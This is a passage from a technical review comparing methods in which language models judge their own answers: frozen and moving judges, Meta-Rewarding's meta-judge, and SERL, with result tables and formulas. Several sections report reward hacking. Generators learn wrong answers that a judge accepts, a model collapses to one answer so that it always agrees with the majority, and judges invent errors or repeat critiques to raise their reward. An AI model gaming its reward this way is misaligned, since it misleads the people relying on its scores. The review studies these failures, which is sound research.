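A second set of experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated answers from four language models for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and explained each rating. Lee and colleagues trained three versions of the joint model on it. One learned to judge overall quality, another learned to judge by one named principle at a time, and the third also learned to give GPT-4's reasons.

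| Training for judging | Agreement with GPT-4's ratings | AlpacaEval win rate before the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 80.5% | 67.4% |
| By principle | 81.6% | 59.3% |
| By principle, with reasons | 84.0% | 65.7% |

A separate reward model scored 79.9%. On AlpacaEval, a model fine-tuned only to answer had a win rate of 68.99%, and every version also trained to judge had a lower one. Training to judge by principle without reasons lowered the win rate by nearly 10 points. Lee and colleagues attribute this drop to the number of judging examples, which rose from about 57,000 to 203,000 and biased the model towards one-token replies. Adding reasons trained the model to write full text again.

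The larger number of examples and the use of voting may also explain part of the gain in judging. The principle-based judge compares two answers under each of the four principles and counts which answer wins more often. The model gives its verdict before its reasons, so the reasons can't guide the verdict. Any benefit from the reasons must come from learning to write them during training.

The better judge didn't produce a clearly better generator. After the loop, the version with reasons won 79.98% on AlpacaEval and the overall-quality version won 80.75%, though the version with reasons gained slightly more because it started lower. On MT-Bench, the version with reasons scored 6.12 and the overall-quality version 6.00. DPO on the original pairs reached 80.25% on AlpacaEval, so SELF-JUDGE's lead over DPO was much smaller there than on HH-Helpful.

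The better judge helped more when it chose among finished answers. A tournament of 16 answers raised the win rate by 8.4 points for the version with reasons and by 3.7 points for the version without. Small differences in accuracy add up over four rounds. If a judge were right in 80.5% of matches, the best answer would win all four rounds 42% of the time, and at 84.0% it would win them 50% of the time. Real tournaments are probably harder, because answers from one model are more alike than the two answers in a test pair.

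All of this judging skill comes from people or GPT-4. HH-Helpful alone supplied many times more human judgements than Yuan and colleagues' seed judge data. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that SELF-JUDGE needs a preference dataset or a strong model to create one. The judge will also learn any flaws in those labels. Where UltraFeedback's ratings were tied, the researchers labelled the longer answer as better, which directly teaches the judge to prefer longer answers. AlpacaEval did not correct for length, so this preference would have raised scores on the benchmark.

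### Frozen and moving copies compared

SELF-JUDGE normally uses the frozen copy as the judge. Lee and colleagues also ran the HH-Helpful experiment with the current generator as its own judge. Neither run included a training signal for the judge's verdicts.

| Judge | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before the loop | 20.26% | 4.19 |
| Current generator (moving) | 42.38% | 4.67 |
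| Starting copy (frozen) | 44.88% | 4.80 |

The frozen judge did slightly better on both benchmarks. Its 2.5-point lead on AlpacaEval amounts to about 20 of the 805 prompts and comes from one run of each kind. The moving judge still produced nine-tenths of the improvement. Whether the judge was frozen or moving mattered far less than whether the answers were fresh or stored.

Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, made the same comparison with a different kind of judgement. Their judge writes a sentence or two on what an answer lacks. A separate model turns the answer and the criticism into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the answer's score is the cosine similarity between the two:

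$$
\text{score} = \frac{S_1 \cdot S_2}{\lVert S_1 \rVert \, \lVert S_2 \rVert}
$$

Here *S₁* is the answer and *S₂* is the criticism. The idea is that a criticism of a nearly complete answer will stay close to what the answer already covers. If the judge finds nothing missing, the score is 1. The main advantage of this method is that it produces few ties. The same judge scored 42.78% of pairs equally when it gave marks out of 10, but only 2.00% with the new method.

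The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an online form of DPO, in which the model writes new answers throughout training. In one run the frozen starting model wrote the criticisms, and in another the current model wrote them. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model with the original on 1,000 prompts. The trained model won 52.0% of the comparisons with the frozen judge and 51.3% with the current model as judge. Training with ordinary marks out of 10 gave 50.1%, and training with a judge that chose at random gave 49.9%.

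Stranges and Yang report that these differences are not statistically significant. The gap between the frozen and moving judges is seven prompts, and the standard error of each win rate is about 1.6 points. Training loss fell further with the frozen judge, by 0.0059 compared with 0.0033, but this mainly shows that its labels were easier to fit. DPO's loss starts at 0.69, so both reductions are under 1%. The models, including the moving judge, had probably changed very little by the end of training.

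A similar doubt applies to SELF-JUDGE. Both experiments used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. This may have kept the changing judge close to the frozen one, making the two look more alike than they would after more extensive training.

### The argument from unstable targets

Stranges and Yang had predicted that the frozen judge would do better. When the generator and the judge share weights, each update to the generator also changes the standard used to score its next answers, so the same answer may win early in training and lose later. A frozen judge may be weaker, but it applies the same standard throughout. Stranges and Yang present this as a hypothesis, and their results are too close to test it.

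*Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains language models for chemistry, gives the same reason for freezing the judge. A shifting reward makes it harder to tell which of the generator's choices earned it. Freezing the judge also makes the experiment easier to interpret, because any improvement must come from the generator rather than from an interaction between two changing models.

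Besides being unstable, a moving judge can drift in the generator's favour, so that scores rise without any improvement in the answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues observed this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), using a simpler kind of self-judging. Their model answered each mathematics problem 32 times, and the system treated the most common final answer as correct. At first this worked almost as well as training on the true answers. But on a large, difficult set of problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, which guaranteed agreement and therefore full reward.

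When Shafayat and colleagues used fixed majority answers from the starting model as labels, training remained stable and accuracy was about as high as when the labels were updated during training. Giving every problem the same answer no longer produced a high reward, because that answer would disagree with most of the fixed labels. This result supports freezing more strongly than either direct comparison of judges does. But a majority vote measures only agreement, whereas a prompted judge reads the answers and may be less likely to reward an empty one.

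### When the generator outgrows its judge

The usual objection to freezing the judge is that it can't keep up as the generator improves. Yuan and colleagues made this objection to frozen reward models, and it applies equally to a frozen copy of the generator. As the generator changes, it writes answers unlike any the judge saw in training, and the judge's verdicts become less reliable. If the answers become good enough, the judge may no longer be able to tell which is better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a fixed judge falls behind, but also that a judge and generator that adapt to each other may come to rely on the same shortcuts unless something outside the loop keeps them on task.

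Longer experiments do show frozen judges failing. In *Cooper* (2025), a generator training on mathematics against a fixed reward model collapsed at around step 120, its accuracy falling from 58% to below 52% as its rewards rose towards the maximum. The collapse did not occur when the reward model kept training alongside the generator. In *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a frozen reward model kept pace for three rounds out of ten before progress levelled off. Both papers compared the frozen judge with one that received further training of its own, so neither shows that a judge would keep up merely by sharing the generator's weights.

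The generator may also learn to exploit a frozen judge rather than outgrow it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems against frozen judges that saw no reference solution. The case most like SELF-JUDGE paired a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with a judge of the same size and family. Over 150 steps, the share of held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 78% to 99%, while the share that were correct fell from 61% to 43%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose from 66% to 78% and accuracy stayed at 61%. Rewarding the same generator for correct answers raised its accuracy by about 5 points, so the training method could improve the generator.

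Nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the generators they judged. The generators had found the kinds of wrong answer that the judges accepted from the start, without surpassing the judges in capability. A frozen judge can therefore fail long before the generator surpasses it, and the remedy would be to start with a more accurate judge. Judges that better separated right from wrong answers before training were generally fooled less by the end. However, these runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, whereas DPO's reference model gives SELF-JUDGE some protection of that kind.

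One larger experiment found that a judge that changed along with the generator worked better than a frozen one. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-32B on medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with marking criteria written by physicians. Each question has about 11 criteria. The judge decides whether an answer meets each one, and the system adds up the points. On the benchmark's hardest questions, marked by GPT-4.1, the model scored 0.446 after training with a frozen copy of Qwen3-32B as judge, compared with 0.486 and 0.500 in two runs that used the current generator as judge.

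The generator's judging did not deteriorate, although nothing in the loop trained it. In the run with the frozen judge, the generator's agreement with physicians went from 0.670 to 0.675, where 1 is perfect. When Ye and colleagues added 1,000 of GPT-4.1's gradings as explicit judge training, the smaller Qwen3-8B gave better answers (its score rose from 0.354 to 0.380), but the 32B model gave worse ones. They suspect that the larger model already judged well enough and that learning to judge interfered with learning to answer. SELF-JUDGE's joint training had also shown such interference.

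The marking criteria may explain why a moving judge was safe here. Physicians had already decided what counts as a good answer, so a judge that only has to decide whether an answer mentions a particular symptom has little room to drift. The moving version was slightly worse in SELF-JUDGE, where the judge applies a general preference learned from examples, and it collapsed with majority voting, which has no outside standard. The three experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this pattern, but it fits the survey's warning about loops that have no outside check to keep them on task.

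A developer can also choose something between the two. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, took majority answers from a copy of the generator that followed it slowly, each update mixing a little of the generator's current weights into the copy:

$$
\pi_{\text{copy}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\pi_{\text{copy}} + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{generator}}
$$

With α close to 1, the labels improve as the generator does but change too slowly for the generator to benefit from a sudden shortcut. With Qwen3-8B-Base, this method beat majority voting by the current generator on three of four mathematics benchmarks.

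The simplest compromise is to freeze the judge during each round and replace it between rounds, which is in effect what Yuan and colleagues' loop does. Lee and colleagues tried this with the version of SELF-JUDGE that gives reasons, using each trained generator as both the starting point and the frozen judge for the next round. The answers improved each round, but by less each time, and the model kept its ability to judge without further judge training. The evidence that it kept this ability is indirect, because they measured judging by whether a tournament still improved the model's answers on AlpacaEval, which could happen even if the judge's agreement with people was slowly declining.

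## Meta-Rewarding: training the judge on judgements of its judgements

SELF-JUDGE and the original self-rewarding loop both stop training the judge once the loop begins. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argued that this is the loop's main weakness. Four of them had worked on the original experiment.

Wu and colleagues object that the loop's loss applies only to answers. If the answers improve but the judging does not, further rounds will eventually stop helping, which is called *saturation*. The generator might also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Wu and colleagues therefore gave the model a third role, the *meta-judge*, which compares two judgements of the same answer. DPO then trains the model to write judgements like the preferred one.

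Saturation was mostly a prediction when the Meta-Rewarding paper was written, since Yuan and colleagues' win rates were still rising when their experiment ended. A later re-run by Zhou and colleagues supports the prediction. With an untrained judge, the length-controlled win rate (corrected for graders' preference for long answers) fell from 26.74% to 24.01% over successive rounds. But a weak judge is only one possible cause. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) attributes saturation to winning and losing answers becoming too similar, and reports large gains from changing the pairs instead of training the judge.

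### How a round works

Wu and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on the seed judge data from the original experiment, so their method supplements that data. Each of the four rounds used 5,000 new prompts.

For each prompt, the model writes 7 answers and judges each answer 11 times, using Yuan and colleagues' five-point prompt. An answer's score is the average of its valid judgements. In early tests, using more than 11 judgements did not bring the scores closer to human preferences.

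The original loop would now pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. To stop answers from growing longer each round, Wu and colleagues treat answers with similar scores as equally good. A parameter ρ sets how wide the top and bottom groups are:

$$
\text{top: } s \ge (1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min}, \qquad \text{bottom: } s \le (1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}
$$

Here *s* is an answer's score, and *S*_max and *S*_min are the highest and lowest scores for that prompt. The winner is the shortest answer in the top group, and the loser is the longest in the bottom group. If the scores run from 3.6 to 4.6 and ρ is 0.3, any answer scoring at least 4.3 can win and any answer scoring at most 3.9 can lose. When ρ is 0, length has no influence.

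The judge's training pairs come from the answer whose 11 scores vary most, because the judge is least certain about that answer. The meta-judge reads the question, the answer, the scoring rubric and two of the judgements. It explains which judgement applies the rubric more accurately and names a winner. It compares every pair of judgements twice, once in each order.

Swapping the order is not enough to remove position bias, so the researchers also weight the wins. If *w₁* is the number of wins by the judgement shown first and *w₂* the number by the judgement shown second, the weights are

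$$
\omega_1 = \frac{w_2}{w_1+w_2}, \qquad \omega_2 = \frac{w_1}{w_1+w_2}
$$

If the meta-judge picks the judgement shown first 60% of the time, a win from the first position counts 0.4 and a win from the second counts 0.6. A judgement that wins in both orders earns 1.0. If the meta-judge picks whichever judgement is shown first in both orders, each earns 0.4, so neither gains an advantage.

The next step turns these results into one score per judgement, an Elo score like those used to rank chess players. The scores ε are the ones that best explain the results:

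$$
\max_{\varepsilon} \sum_{m,n} B_{mn}\, \log \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)
$$

where *B_mn* is the weighted number of times that judgement *m* beat judgement *n*. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, applied to judgements instead of answers. The judgements with the highest and lowest Elo scores become a preference pair.

The meta-judge preferred long judgements, so the researchers discarded pairs in which the winning judgement exceeded a length limit. They then used DPO to train the model on the answer pairs and judgement pairs together, and the new checkpoint took over all three roles.

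### What the judge training costs

Eleven judgements make 55 pairs, and comparing each in both orders takes 110 meta-judgements per prompt. The table shows how many texts the model must write for 5,000 prompts.

| Texts written | Original loop (4 answers, 3 judgements each) | Wu and colleagues' loop without a meta-judge | With a meta-judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 20,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
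| Judgements | 60,000 | 385,000 | 385,000 |
| Meta-judgements | 0 | 0 | up to 550,000 |
| Total | 80,000 | 420,000 | up to 970,000 |

Meta-judging more than doubles the number of texts in a round. Each comparison also needs a long prompt, which includes two full judgements along with the rubric, question and answer. The round yields at most 5,000 judgement pairs, one for every 110 comparisons.

Developers could avoid most of this computation by using an external reward model, which scores each answer without generating text. Wu and colleagues tried using Starling-RM-34B, which has 34 billion parameters, to choose the answer pairs. After one round, the length-controlled win rate was 24.63%, compared with 27.85% when the model judged its own answers. They suspect that Starling scored long answers too highly. Self-Play Preference Optimization, which also relied on an external reward model, reached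 38.77% from the same starting model, close to Meta-Rewarding's final result.

### Meta-Rewarding against Self-Rewarding

To isolate the effect of the meta-judge, Wu and colleagues also ran the self-rewarding loop in the same setup, with length control but without training on judgements. They tested both versions on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

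| Checkpoint | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: Self-Rewarding | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: Meta-Rewarding | Arena-Hard: Self-Rewarding | Arena-Hard: Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 25.47% | 25.47% | 24.2% (22.2–26.0) | 24.2% (22.2–26.0) |
| Round 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% | 23.2% (21.5–25.1) | 25.1% (23.2–26.9) |
| Round 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% | 26.3% (24.2–28.6) | 27.4% (25.4–29.4) |
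| Round 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% | 28.2% (26.2–30.1) | 27.6% (25.3–30.2) |
| Round 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% | 27.3% (25.3–29.5) | 29.1% (26.8–31.2) |

Meta-Rewarding finished ahead of the loop with an untrained judge on both benchmarks. That loop still gained 10.0 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 14.0 for Meta-Rewarding, so more than two-thirds of the improvement did not require judge training. On Arena-Hard, the two methods' intervals overlap in every round.

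The evidence for saturation rests on the fourth round, when Self-Rewarding gained only 0.6 points on AlpacaEval after gaining 4.5 in the third. Before that, it had improved faster each round. A fifth round would have helped show whether it had stopped improving.

After round 4, the lead on AlpacaEval was almost 4 points, equivalent to about 32 of the 805 prompts. The standard error of each win rate is roughly 1.7 points. In rounds 1 and 3 the lead was under 1 point, which is smaller than the 1.65-point gap between the researchers' own score for the original Llama model (24.57%) and the published score (22.92%). That gap probably arose because the two tests formatted the prompts differently.

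### Did the trained judge make the difference?

Wu and colleagues attribute Meta-Rewarding's lead to its better judge, but the timing does not fit this explanation well. Only the first two rounds included judgement pairs, and the last two trained the model on answers alone. The lead had almost disappeared by the end of round 3, and most of the final gap opened in round 4.

The effect could have been delayed, because each checkpoint labels the pairs for the following round. Judge agreement at each checkpoint makes it possible to check this. Wu and colleagues measured it in three ways, counting ties as half an agreement in the first two:

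- **GPT-4's pairs.** The original Llama model wrote two answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 compared them in both orders. The test used the 170 pairs on which GPT-4's verdict stayed the same.
- **The judge's own pairs.** The judge ranked seven answers from the original Llama model, and GPT-4 then compared the judge's best and worst choices.
- **Human rankings.** The judge scored answers to 190 held-out Open Assistant prompts that people had ranked.

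| Checkpoint | GPT-4's pairs: Self- | GPT-4's pairs: Meta- | Judge's own pairs: Self- | Judge's own pairs: Meta- | Human rankings: Self- | Human rankings: Meta- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 51.5% | 51.5% | 61.7% | 61.7% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Round 1 | 56.5% | 56.5% | 55.2% | 60.1% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| Round 2 | 52.7% | 55.1% | 54.9% | 61.6% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| Round 3 | 55.7% | 58.6% | 61.1% | 63.4% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
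| Round 4 | 53.0% | 57.4% | 64.4% | 64.5% | 61.5% | 63.0% |

The round-3 Meta-Rewarding checkpoint, which labelled the pairs for round 4, beat its Self-Rewarding counterpart on all three tests, which supports Wu and colleagues' explanation. But better judging did not reliably produce faster improvement in answers. The round-2 checkpoint had a larger lead over its counterpart on the judge's own pairs, yet after it labelled the pairs for round 3, Meta-Rewarding's win rate rose by 2.8 points while Self-Rewarding's rose by 4.5.

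The clearest sign of a benefit is on the judge's own pairs. Training on answers alone lowered agreement by nearly 7 points over the first two rounds, and adding judgement pairs prevented most of that decline. Even with those pairs, agreement never rose above its starting level in those rounds, and it improved only afterwards, when the model was training on answers alone. The untrained judge improved faster in the later rounds, and by round 4 the two were practically equal, at 64.50% and 64.44%. This test therefore does not show that explicit training gave the judge a lasting advantage.

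Each judge chose its own pairs in that test, so the two judges faced different questions. A judge could score well by picking pairs of answers with an obvious difference. On the 170 pairs chosen by GPT-4, which were the same for every judge, Meta-Rewarding led by 4.5 points after round 4. But each figure has a standard error of nearly 4 points, and all the figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

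The results for human agreement are less favourable. Agreement fell by more than 5 points in the first round of judge training, rose well above its starting level in the second, and then fell to slightly below that level. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model's answers had become unlike the human-written answers in the test. This could explain the decline after the second round, but it also makes the human test weaker evidence that judge training worked.

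The two runs also differed in their length settings. Self-Rewarding, the baseline, kept ρ at 0 for three rounds, which left most of its length control off, and raised it to 0.1 in the fourth. Meta-Rewarding used 0.32 in the second and third rounds and 0.4 in the fourth. In round 1, both runs discarded pairs with very long winning answers. Raising the baseline's ρ to 0.3 in round 4 gave a win rate of 35.83%, still well below Meta-Rewarding's 39.44%, so the final setting alone does not explain the gap. The researchers did not test whether stronger length control in the second and third rounds would have helped the baseline.

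They also chose checkpoints from different points in training. In round 2, for example, they kept the baseline after one pass through the data and the Meta-Rewarding model after four. A cleaner test would keep these settings the same and swap only the judges, so that each labels the other model's answers. If better judging caused the lead, the model trained on the Meta-Rewarding judge's labels should still come out ahead.

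### How the meta-judge inflated the scores

Training the judge also strengthened the meta-judge's bias toward higher scores. When two judgements gave the same answer different scores, the meta-judge preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time in round 1 and 98% of the time in round 2, after one round of training.

Position bias also grew. When two judgements gave the same score, the meta-judge chose the one shown first in 48% of comparisons in round 1 and 88% in round 2. By round 2, it almost always chose the judgement with the higher score, or the one shown first if the scores were equal. Where the scores differed, sorting the judgements by score would have produced nearly the same labels without the comparisons.

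The sharp rise probably came from feedback between the roles. If the meta-judge slightly prefers high scores, the winning judgement in a training pair tends to be the more generous one. DPO then makes generous judgements more likely, and the same updated model acts as the next meta-judge. Selecting the answers with the most varied scores may have strengthened this bias, because it gave the model many pairs that differed in generosity. An average of those scores might often have been more accurate than the highest one.

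Over two rounds of judge training, the average score for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to above 4.7. DPO uses only the order of the scores, so a uniform rise would do no harm. But the scale ends at 5, so higher scores leave less room to separate good answers from better ones. The judge partly compensated by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although it was told to use whole points. Wu and colleagues still concluded that the inflation made it harder for the judge to tell answers apart.

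*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that position bias hindered further progress in round 3, and that from that round on, training used only answers. The method, meant to keep the generator from saturating, therefore reached its own limits after two rounds. The paper suggests finer scoring criteria or direct comparisons between answers as possible remedies.

### What trains the meta-judge?

Nothing in the loop rewards the meta-judge for being right. Its skill is emergent, as the judge's was in the original loop, so Wu and colleagues' own objection applies to it too. If the judge improves but the meta-judge does not, judge training should eventually saturate. A fourth role could train the meta-judge, but that role would then need training too.

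One reply is that comparing judgements might be so much easier than making them that a model can do it well enough without training. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with people and language models in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. The first reviewer reads two answers to a question and gives an answer of their own. A second reviewer reads those answers and two such reviews, and a third reads the reviews of the reviews.

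Extra levels of review raised people's accuracy on school mathematics questions from 66.3% for initial answers to 82.5% after one review, 90.6% after two and 93.8% after three. Part of the gain came from having more attempts. A majority vote among initial answers, with about the same total effort as two levels of review, reached 81.8%, which was still less accurate than the reviews. People did not generally need more time at the higher levels.

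Language models gained much less. When one of the two items under review was right and the other wrong, Wen and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B reached the correct answer 42.3% of the time at the first level and 46.5% at the second, while Qwen2.5 14B went from 55.5% to 55.7%. When both items were wrong, the second-level reviewers found the correct answer in fewer than 5% of cases, so the extra level mostly passed on the mistakes it received.

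These models are similar in size to the one in the Meta-Rewarding experiment. *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (2025) tested a model from the same family more directly, using a short meta-judging prompt based on Wu and colleagues' method. When Llama-3.1-8B reviewed its own judgements, 39% to 60% of those it approved were correct, depending on the type of task. A more capable judge reached 61% to 74% with the same kind of prompt. An 8-billion-parameter model was therefore a weak starting point for Meta-Rewarding, though meta-judging may become more useful as models improve.

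Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) reach a similar conclusion in their survey, *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*. Models that judge one another share many biases, so adding layers of judging mostly checks whether judgements are consistent, not whether they are true. The growing preference for high scores is an example, since the judge and the meta-judge came to share the same error.

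### Ending the regress with human labels

Developers can end the regress by bringing in outside information. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* for a verifier that lists the errors in a mathematical proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Their first version rewarded the verifier for matching an expert's score, but the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while listing errors that weren't in it.

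Experts therefore graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used the grades to train a meta-verifier. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the score. Its own score, *R*_meta, then became part of the verifier's reward:

$$
R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}
$$

Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score earns no reward if the analysis behind it is worthless. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same. The same meta-verifier supplied the reward and measured this improvement, so the verifier may partly have learned to produce whatever the meta-verifier scores highly. Better analyses help if someone uses the listed errors to repair a proof, but they would not have helped a loop like Wu and colleagues', which uses only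 the score from each judgement.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) gives the meta-verifier an even simpler task. The meta-verifier receives an expert's list of the errors in the proof and is instructed only to check whether the verifier found the same errors, not to grade the proof again. This takes much less mathematical skill than judging the analysis unaided, but it requires expert annotations for every proof used in training.

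Human labels do not remove the risk that a judge will exploit its reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a judge for writing critiques similar to human ones. When the reward measured how many of the human points the judge had covered, the judge learned to write too many critiques. The researchers then switched to a measure that also penalised irrelevant points. After long training on this measure, the judge began to repeat the same critique many times, and its reward for critiques kept rising while its reward for correct verdicts fell.

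### A re-run without seed judge data

Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), an outside group, have since repeated both methods on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, in *SERL*. They left out the seed judge data because they wanted to compare methods without external supervision. The table gives the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Checkpoint | Self-Rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 52.37% | 52.37% |
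| Round 1 | 51.29% | 54.73% |
| Round 2 | 50.00% | 53.79% |
| Round 3 | 51.21% | 53.76% |
| Round 4 | – | 52.45% |

Meta-Rewarding did better than Self-Rewarding in each of the three shared rounds, which agrees with the original comparison. But its only gain came in the first round, and by the fourth it had returned to its starting level, so training the judge did not prevent saturation here.

Meta-Rewarding's advantage did not extend to other tasks either. Ou and colleagues compared each checkpoint with their own system on 300 summaries and 300 stories. The best Self-Rewarding checkpoint won 40.5% of the summary comparisons and 44.8% of the story comparisons, counting ties as half a win. The best Meta-Rewarding checkpoint won 40.8% and 43.3%.

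The re-run is a limited test of the original method because it left out the seed judge data that Wu and colleagues had relied on, started from a much stronger model, and served as a baseline for a competing system. It also includes no measure of how well the judges agreed with people. The meta-judge may have done poorly because the judge had never learned to use the scoring rubric properly.

SERL, Ou and colleagues' system, also trains the judge but has no meta-judge. The model writes 4 answers and compares each of the 6 pairs 4 times, twice in each order. An answer's reward is its share of wins. A judgement earns +1 if the answer it prefers ranks higher overall and −1 if it ranks lower. SERL then trains the model on answers and judgements together, using a form of GRPO. It uses 24 judgements per prompt, compared with 77 judgements and up to 110 meta-judgements in Meta-Rewarding.

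SERL's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 59.90%, but only 54.50% without the reward for judgements. Ou and colleagues removed only that reward, so this tests explicit judge training more directly than Wu and colleagues' comparison does. The result supports training the judge, but controlling position bias helped at least as much, since the win rate fell to 54.01% when they stopped swapping the order of the answers.

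The judgement reward measures agreement with the model's own majority. During training, its average rose from about 0.45 to 0.6, so roughly 80% of judgements matched the group ranking by the end, up from about 73%. Ou and colleagues treat this as evidence of reliable judging, but a judge could also become more consistent by applying the same bias every time. Unlike majority voting in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, SERL did not collapse, but its main runs lasted only a few dozen steps, compared with several hundred in that experiment.

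A judge can also be improved without changing its weights. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) keeps the judge frozen and repeatedly revises its prompt. In one experiment, ordinary training raised a 27-billion-parameter generator's score from 0.374 to 0.392, while training with the revised prompts raised it to 0.516. When a frozen 9-billion-parameter model filled every role except the generator's, including revising the prompts, the revised prompts still raised the score from 0.418 to 0.521. These results support Wu and colleagues' premise that a better judge can keep the generator improving, but the improvement came from clearer instructions to the judge, without training on judgements.

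## Self-Consistent Internal Rewards: testing whether the untrained judge keeps up

Meta-Rewarding assumes that an untrained judge improves more slowly than the answers it scores. Zhou and colleagues looked for this lag by comparing two judges within the same model, the prompted one and the implicit reward, and based a training method called Self-Consistent Internal Rewards on the result. If both judges can recognise a better answer, they should usually prefer the same one.

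### How often the two judges disagree

Zhou and colleagues ran the ordinary self-rewarding loop on Mistral-7B for three rounds. After each round, the new checkpoint's two judges labelled both the pairs it had just trained on and a fresh set of pairs for the next round.

| Checkpoint | Disagreement on old pairs | Disagreement on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 50.00% | 49.53% |
| After round 2 | 48.61% | 50.33% |
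| After round 3 | 48.29% | 52.47% |

The judges disagreed about as often as two coin flips would. Each round used roughly 3,600 pairs, so the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points. The slight fall on old pairs is therefore near the limit of what chance could explain, and on the last set of new pairs the judges probably disagreed slightly more often than coin flips would.

The disagreement rate alone can't show which judge is wrong. If the judges are right with probabilities *p* and *q*, and their errors are independent, the disagreement rate *d* satisfies

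$$
1 - 2d = (2p-1)(2q-1)
$$

When *d* is 0.5, the left side is zero, so at least one judge must be guessing, but the other could be perfect. If their errors are not independent, each judge could be right on 75% of pairs, provided they never err on the same pair.

Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the earlier labels were bad. DPO fits the implicit reward to labels from the previous checkpoint, so a prompted judge that has since improved will disagree with many of them. The second is that the prompted judge did not improve as expected, because nothing in the loop supervised it. The 50% figure is consistent with both explanations, so it does not show whether the prompted judge improved.

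The first explanation assumes that the implicit reward reproduces its training labels, which the paper does not measure. If it does reproduce them, disagreement on old pairs is disagreement between the prompted judges of two successive checkpoints. If the judges' errors are independent, a disagreement rate of 48.29% means the weaker of the last two judges was right at most 59% of the time. So if judging improved steadily, it was still close to guessing after two rounds.

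A separate accuracy test also suggests that the prompted judge is the weak part. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known labels, the loop's prompted judge was right about 50% of the time for Mistral-7B and 60% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a version already tuned to follow instructions. The implicit reward did better. But Mistral-7B's judge was no better than guessing, so it had no skill to lose. Yuan and colleagues' much larger model agreed with people on 78.7% of pairs before its loop began, and the experiment on Mistral-7B is weak evidence about whether a judge like that would keep up.

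Small models often judge poorly when prompted. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), the untrained Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored answers to school mathematics problems, and its rankings correlated at −0.20 with those of a 30-billion-parameter judge. During DPO training on the small judge's labels, the gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected answers stayed near zero. A poor prompted judge can therefore also leave a model with an uninformative implicit reward.

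In other settings, the implicit reward is the weak one. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found it consistently less accurate than an explicitly trained reward model. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports only modest agreement between the implicit reward and GPT-5.2 on new answers from the model being trained.

### Training the judges to agree

The remedy is to train the two judges towards each other. Let *P* be the probability that answer 1 is better according to the implicit reward, which comes from putting the difference in implicit rewards through the logistic function. Let *Q* be the prompted judge's probability for the same answer. The method reads *Q* from the token that names the winner, averaging over two judging prompts and both orders of the answers. The consistency loss is

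$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{1}[P \text{ confident}]\,\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, \bar P) + H(Q)\big) + \mathbb{1}[Q \text{ confident}]\,\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \bar Q) + H(P)\big)
$$

- **The indicator** 𝟙[*P* confident] is 1 if the implicit reward gives either answer a probability above 0.7, and 0 otherwise. A judge that is unsure teaches the other nothing.
- **The divergence** *D*_KL(*Q* ‖ *P̄*) grows as the prompted judge's probabilities move away from the implicit reward's. The bar means that training treats *P* as a fixed target, so this term changes only *Q*.
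- **The entropy** *H*(*Q*) is largest when the prompted judge gives both answers 0.5. Penalising it stops the judges from agreeing by both being undecided.

The second half of the loss swaps the roles, so a confident prompted judge teaches the implicit reward.

The divergence and the entropy combine into something simpler than either. The first bracket reduces to

$$
-Q \log \bar P - (1-Q)\log(1-\bar P)
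$$

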